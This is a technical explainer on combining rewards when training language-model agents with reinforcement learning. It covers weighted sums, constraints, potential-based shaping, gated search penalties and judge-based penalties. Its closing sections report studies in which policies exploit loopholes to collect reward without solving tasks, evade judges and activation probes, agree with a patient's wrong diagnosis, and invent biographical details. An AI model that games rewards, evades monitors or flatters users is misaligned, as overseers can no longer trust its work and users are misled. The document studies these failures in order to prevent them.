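Switching from one of these answers to another improves completeness or brevity only by reducing the other, so the three answers form what economists call a Pareto front. If completeness has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the combined score is w for the long answer, 1 − w for the one-line answer and always 0.4 for the medium answer. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the medium answer never has the highest combined score.

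On a graph of the two scores, the medium answer lies below the straight line between the other two. Parts of the front that sag inwards like this are called non-convex, and no fixed weights can select a point on them. If the medium answer scored 0.6 on both goals, it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Xu and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues' proof of this limit as a reason to change the weights during training. But in this example, changing the weights would only move the policy between the long answer and the one-line answer. Separate normalisation doesn't help either, because within a group it is another choice of weights.

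The limit matters less if only averages count. A policy that gives the long answer half the time and the one-line answer the other half averages 0.5 on both scores, which beats the medium answer. But a user who wants one reasonable answer is worse off with a random choice between the long and one-line answers. A reward that isn't a weighted sum can favor the medium answer. For example, scoring each response by the lower of its two scores gives the medium answer 0.4 and the others zero.

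### When to set a limit instead of a weight

A weighted sum lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another, which is wrong for some requirements. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations, points out that under GDPO a rollout with a safety violation can still have a positive advantage. If only one rollout in a group of four violates safety, its safety advantage is −1.73. If it is also the only one to succeed on two other goals, its advantages for those add up to +3.46, so training reinforces it.

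Alternatively, the developer can set a constraint, such as violations in at most 1% of rollouts, and train the model to maximise the other rewards within that limit. A common method is to subtract a penalty for each violation, raising the penalty during training while the violation rate is above the limit and lowering it while the rate is below. The developer then doesn't have to guess which weight will produce an acceptable violation rate.

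The right weight can be hard to guess. Liu and colleagues tried to relax the length limit for DeepSeek-R1-7B by reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, these reductions changed the share of responses over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, probably because staying under the limit was much easier than solving the problems.

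Constraints suit requirements where going beyond a set threshold adds little value, such as a length limit, a valid format or a ban on unauthorised payments. A weighted sum is better when any improvement in either goal is worth having. Constraints also need a main reward that measures useful work, because an agent can avoid every violation by refusing every request. A limit on the average number of violations still allows some, so if an assistant must never book a flight without the user's confirmation, a program should block the call before it runs, whatever the reward.

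## When do bonuses and penalties change what the model learns?

Developers often add small bonuses or penalties to the main reward, a practice called reward shaping. Some of these additions give the policy a signal to learn from when success is so rare that most groups of rollouts contain none. Others target the output format, answer length or number of steps. Both kinds can teach the policy behavior the developer didn't want. One family of bonuses provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but a policy trained with the usual form of GRPO learns nothing from these bonuses.

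### A bonus that makes needless searching pay

Suppose a search agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Its developer thinks it searches too rarely and adds a bonus of 0.05 per search, up to ten. The agent then gets a question that needs only two searches.

| Rollout | Searches | Answer | Advantage without bonus | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | correct | +1.00 | 1.10 | +0.56 |
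| B | 10 | correct | +1.00 | 1.50 | +1.30 |
| C | 10 | wrong | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.56 |
| D | 2 | wrong | −1.00 | 0.10 | −1.30 |

Eight pointless searches more than double the advantage of a correct answer. The problem gets worse as the policy improves. If all four answers are correct and only one rollout searches ten times, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73. Cutting the bonus to 0.0005 wouldn't help in that case, because GRPO would scale it back up.

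### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The developer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The theorem is that adding F to the reward never changes which policies are best. For any other kind of step bonus, there is some environment in which it does.

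The reason is that the bonuses cancel along the way. Over a rollout with T steps, their discounted total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end of every rollout, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so the agent's actions can't affect it.

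Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title as the paper, illustrates the theorem with a cyclist. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then give a net reward of 1, so the cyclist does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back subtracts 3, and the round trip gives a net reward of −2, as it would without the bonus. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards the goal but didn't punish it for heading away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

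For the search agent, the potential could be the share of the needed facts found so far and could return to zero once the agent answers.

| Step | Potential afterwards | Bonus (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First search finds one of two facts | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| The agent repeats the search | 0.5 | 0 |
| Another search finds the second fact | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| The agent answers | 0 | −1.0 |

The repeated search earns nothing, and the bonuses add up to zero.

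### Why GRPO cancels them

Standard GRPO gives each rollout a single, undiscounted score. All the rollouts in a group answer the same prompt, so they start from the same state, and potential-based bonuses add the same constant c = −Φ(s₀) to every score. If m is the group's mean without the bonus and s its standard deviation, the new advantage is

Aᵢ = ((rᵢ + c) − (m + c)) / s = (rᵢ − m) / s

which is the old advantage. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of training models to plan, proves this for any constant that a whole group shares. A potential-based bonus is therefore harmless in this setting, and also useless. In particular, it doesn't rescue a group in which every rollout fails.

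If a shaping bonus makes a difference under this kind of GRPO, the setup violates a condition of the theorem. A common violation is leaving the potential above zero at the end of the episode. The search agent would then receive a reward for the facts it had found, even if its answer was wrong. The developer may want that, but it is a second goal and needs its own weight.

A mismatch in the discount is easier to miss. If the developer copies the formula with γ = 0.99 but GRPO adds up the rewards without discounting, the bonuses total −Φ(s₀) minus 0.01 times the sum of the potentials between the first and last states. An agent that spends 20 of those steps in states with a potential of 1 loses 0.2, so the bonus now penalizes staying in promising states.

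### Crediting individual steps

Shaping can help a method that gives each step its own advantage. The agent in the table would get credit for finding the first fact even if it later answered wrongly. Klassen points out that the ideal potential for each state is the expected future reward under the best policy, because a bad step then lowers the shaped reward immediately. Nobody knows that value in advance, but a rough estimate can be enough. Ng and colleagues based the potential on the distance to the goal in their experiments with a simulated grid.

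*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* (2025) argues that merging intermediate rewards into one score per rollout makes the advantages inaccurate, and adapts GRPO and PPO to use turn-level rewards. But step rewards can also fail in ways that a total wouldn't show.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, agents carried out household tasks in a text-based game and, before each action, predicted what they would see next. The bonus at each step was 0.1 times the change in the prediction's accuracy, which ranged from 0 to 1. These changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the bonuses could never add more than 0.1 to a rollout's reward, compared with 10 for completing the task.

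The theorem doesn't cover this design, although the design looks safe. The potential depended on the policy's own predictions as well as on the state of the game, so the policy could raise it by seeking out predictable situations. The training software also compared each step's reward with those of all the other steps in the group, up to 200 of them, instead of comparing totals. When every rollout failed, dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnified the tiny bonuses. The table shows results for a four-billion-parameter policy, averaged over the last six checks in training.

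| Bonus | GRPO calculation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | standard | 49.5% |
| Prediction | standard | 1.0% |
| Random, varying as much as the prediction bonus | standard | 23.4% |
| Prediction | standard, dropping groups with no success | 39.6% |
| Prediction | no division by standard deviation | 51.6% |
| None | no division by standard deviation | 52.6% |

With the prediction bonus and standard GRPO, the policy learned to predict perfectly but completed no tasks. Removing the division prevented this collapse, but the policy then did no better than one trained without the bonus. The random bonus also did a lot of harm, though the policy never settled into complete failure, probably because it could not control a random number. These are mostly single runs, so a gap of a few points means little. The collapse happened at all three model sizes, and neither further training nor removing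 the division afterwards reversed it.

A reward for the final answer alone punishes good tool calls whenever the answer is wrong. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* addresses this with a three-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 10,000 samples, that scores every call. The paper warns that adding these scores directly to GRPO or PPO can teach the policy to make fewer calls to avoid penalties. A policy gains by making no calls if the average call scores −0.2, and by making more if it scores +0.2, as with the search bonus. The paper instead calculates advantages turn by turn and refines how it assigns credit. The resulting policies consistently beat those trained only on final answers, both at answering questions by search and at solving mathematics problems with Python.

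### Penalising searches only when the answer is right

A gate is a simpler safeguard. The secondary reward counts only if the rollout succeeds at the main task, so the policy can't earn it by failing with little effort.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a gate to stop search agents from searching too much. They first trained an agent with a reward for the answer alone. By step 50 it was searching on almost every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence. A fixed penalty on searches reduced their number, but the agent also stopped making searches it needed. Accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250.

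Their method works out how much searching each question requires. For every question, the current policy produces one group of rollouts without access to search and another with it. There are three cases:

- If at least two rollouts without search are correct, the question doesn't need searching, and every search counts as surplus.
- If none of those is correct but some rollouts with search are, only searches beyond the smallest number used by any correct rollout count as surplus.
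- In all other cases, no search counts as surplus.

The reward is the word-overlap F1 score of the answer. If that score is exactly 1, the program subtracts α for each surplus search. This penalty starts only in a second stage of training, after accuracy has stopped improving.

The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks, as graded by GPT-4, and the average number of searches per question. Search-R1 rewards only the final result, while HiPRAG also rewards individual search steps.

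| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| SAAS, penalty from the start | 40.9% | 0.95 | | |
| SAAS, search needs fixed before training | 42.8% | 1.07 | | |

With the 7B policy, SAAS scored about one point lower in accuracy than HiPRAG but made fewer than half as many searches. With the 3B policy, SAAS was more accurate than HiPRAG, but this lead is less secure because requiring one, three or four correct rollouts without search, instead of two, gave accuracy between 43.0% and 43.7%, about the same as HiPRAG.

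The fourth row is the most informative about gating. That policy had the gate but no first stage, and it lost almost five points of accuracy. A gate stops the program from penalising wrong answers for their searches, but the correct rollouts that searched least still score highest. A policy that learns to skip searches on easy questions may also skip them on hard ones. Tang and colleagues' fixed penalty differed from SAAS in several ways, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the gate.

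Combining a gate with partial credit can also make an imperfect answer earn more than a correct one. Suppose α is 0.1 and a rollout gives the correct two-word answer after three surplus searches. It earns 0.7. If the rollout adds one unnecessary word to the answer, its F1 score drops to 0.8, but the gate closes and the search penalty no longer applies, so it earns 0.8. The developer can prevent this by capping the total penalty below the smallest amount that an imperfect answer loses.

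### What a gate costs when success is rare

A gated reward has no effect on a group with no successes or, when correctness is scored 0 or 1, on a group with only one. If the only correct rollout earns 0.7 instead of 1 and the others earn zero, GRPO's rescaling gives that rollout the same advantage as a reward of 1 would. The secondary reward can influence learning only when at least two rollouts in the group succeed and differ in the quality it measures.

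| Chance that a rollout succeeds | Groups of eight with at least two successes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 96% |

This delay is mostly helpful for a search penalty, since the policy should learn to answer questions before it learns to search less. But a gate is the wrong choice if the policy needs the secondary skill to succeed at all. A policy that can't yet write a valid tool call will never meet the condition of a gate that requires a successful call, so a format reward has to apply from the start of training.

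Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) ran into this kind of problem in *CODESCOUT* when training agents to find the parts of a software project that a programmer must change to fix a reported fault. The reward was the sum of three F1 scores, for files, modules and functions, so it ranged from 0 to 3. In early experiments, their 14-billion-parameter agent often used up all its turns without submitting anything, and the rewards fell almost to zero. They added a bonus of 1 for finishing on exactly the fourth turn, the last one allowed. A gate would have helped little, because an agent can't succeed without submitting an answer.

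The bonus is flawed because it can reward a slower, less accurate agent more than a perfect one. An agent that finds everything by the third turn earns 3, while one that scores 0.7 on all three measures and finishes on the fourth turn earns 3.1. With a limit of four turns, waiting wastes little time, but with a limit of fifty the same bonus would teach the agent to waste a lot. The agent trained with the bonus reached a function-level F1 of 40.3% on a standard benchmark, compared with 36.8% for a four-billion-parameter version trained without it. The first agent was also larger and had six times as many training examples, so the difference is weak evidence of the bonus's effect.

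Part of the original problem may have come from how Sutawika and colleagues handle rollouts that run out of steps. They leave these rollouts out of the update, so training doesn't directly discourage them. If the early experiments did the same, a penalty for not submitting might have worked without rewarding delay. They also tried bonuses for making several tool calls at once, but these hurt overall performance. They ended up asking for parallel calls in the prompt instead, which is worth trying before any bonus.

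### Using a judge as a penalty

A judge can also look for cheating while a rule provides the main reward, and the program subtracts a penalty whenever the judge flags a rollout. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested this, with ten runs per setting, on programming problems where a loophole let the policy collect the full reward without solving the problem. The judge was accurate before training, but most of the policies trained against it still learned to use the loophole. They were only slightly better at programming than the untrained model and far worse than policies trained without the loophole.

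The study's rewards make it possible to work out how good such a judge has to be. Passing the tests earned 3 and code that ran earned 0.5, so using the loophole earned 3.5. Suppose the penalty is 3, the judge catches a share d of the cheating, and it wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and its code always runs, the average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3d

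honest attempt: 3p + 0.5 − 0.3

At a success rate of 35%, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 1.25, and cheating gets less than that once the judge catches more than 75% of it. At a success rate of 10%, an honest attempt averages 0.5, the same as cheating when the judge catches every case. This helps explain why easier problems reduced cheating. Without a judge, all the runs on the hard problems learned to use the loophole, compared with 60% on the easy ones. By this calculation, cheating would get more reward than an honest attempt in both cases, but the policy has more correct solutions to learn from when the problems are easy.

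The calculation also assumes that d stays constant, which it didn't. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% during training. Three other language models not used in the training lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on the same outputs, so a developer can't assume that a second judge will notice what the first one misses. Simulated judges that made random mistakes prevented cheating at least as well as real judges that had been equally or more accurate before training, as Plesner and colleagues' results would suggest.

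Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating. Stronger ones suppressed it better but also gave the policy more to gain from avoiding detection. This was clearest with probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activity instead of its output. With the heaviest penalties, some policies gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged rollouts from training instead of penalizing them stopped policies from changing their internal activity to evade the probes, but didn't help with judges.

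Three changes together worked better on two other tasks: a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging a response, and easier problems in place of some of the hardest. In one of these tasks, a medical chat, a policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The improved penalty reduced this behaviour to the level seen in training without the loophole, without lowering medical accuracy.

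In the other task, the policy wrote short biographies and could raise its reward by inventing details. The improved judge stopped nearly all of this, and 32% of claims were correct, compared with 11% without a judge. But the loophole came entirely from the weight on detail, which the reward counted twice. When the reward counted detail once, policies trained without a judge got 49% of claims correct.
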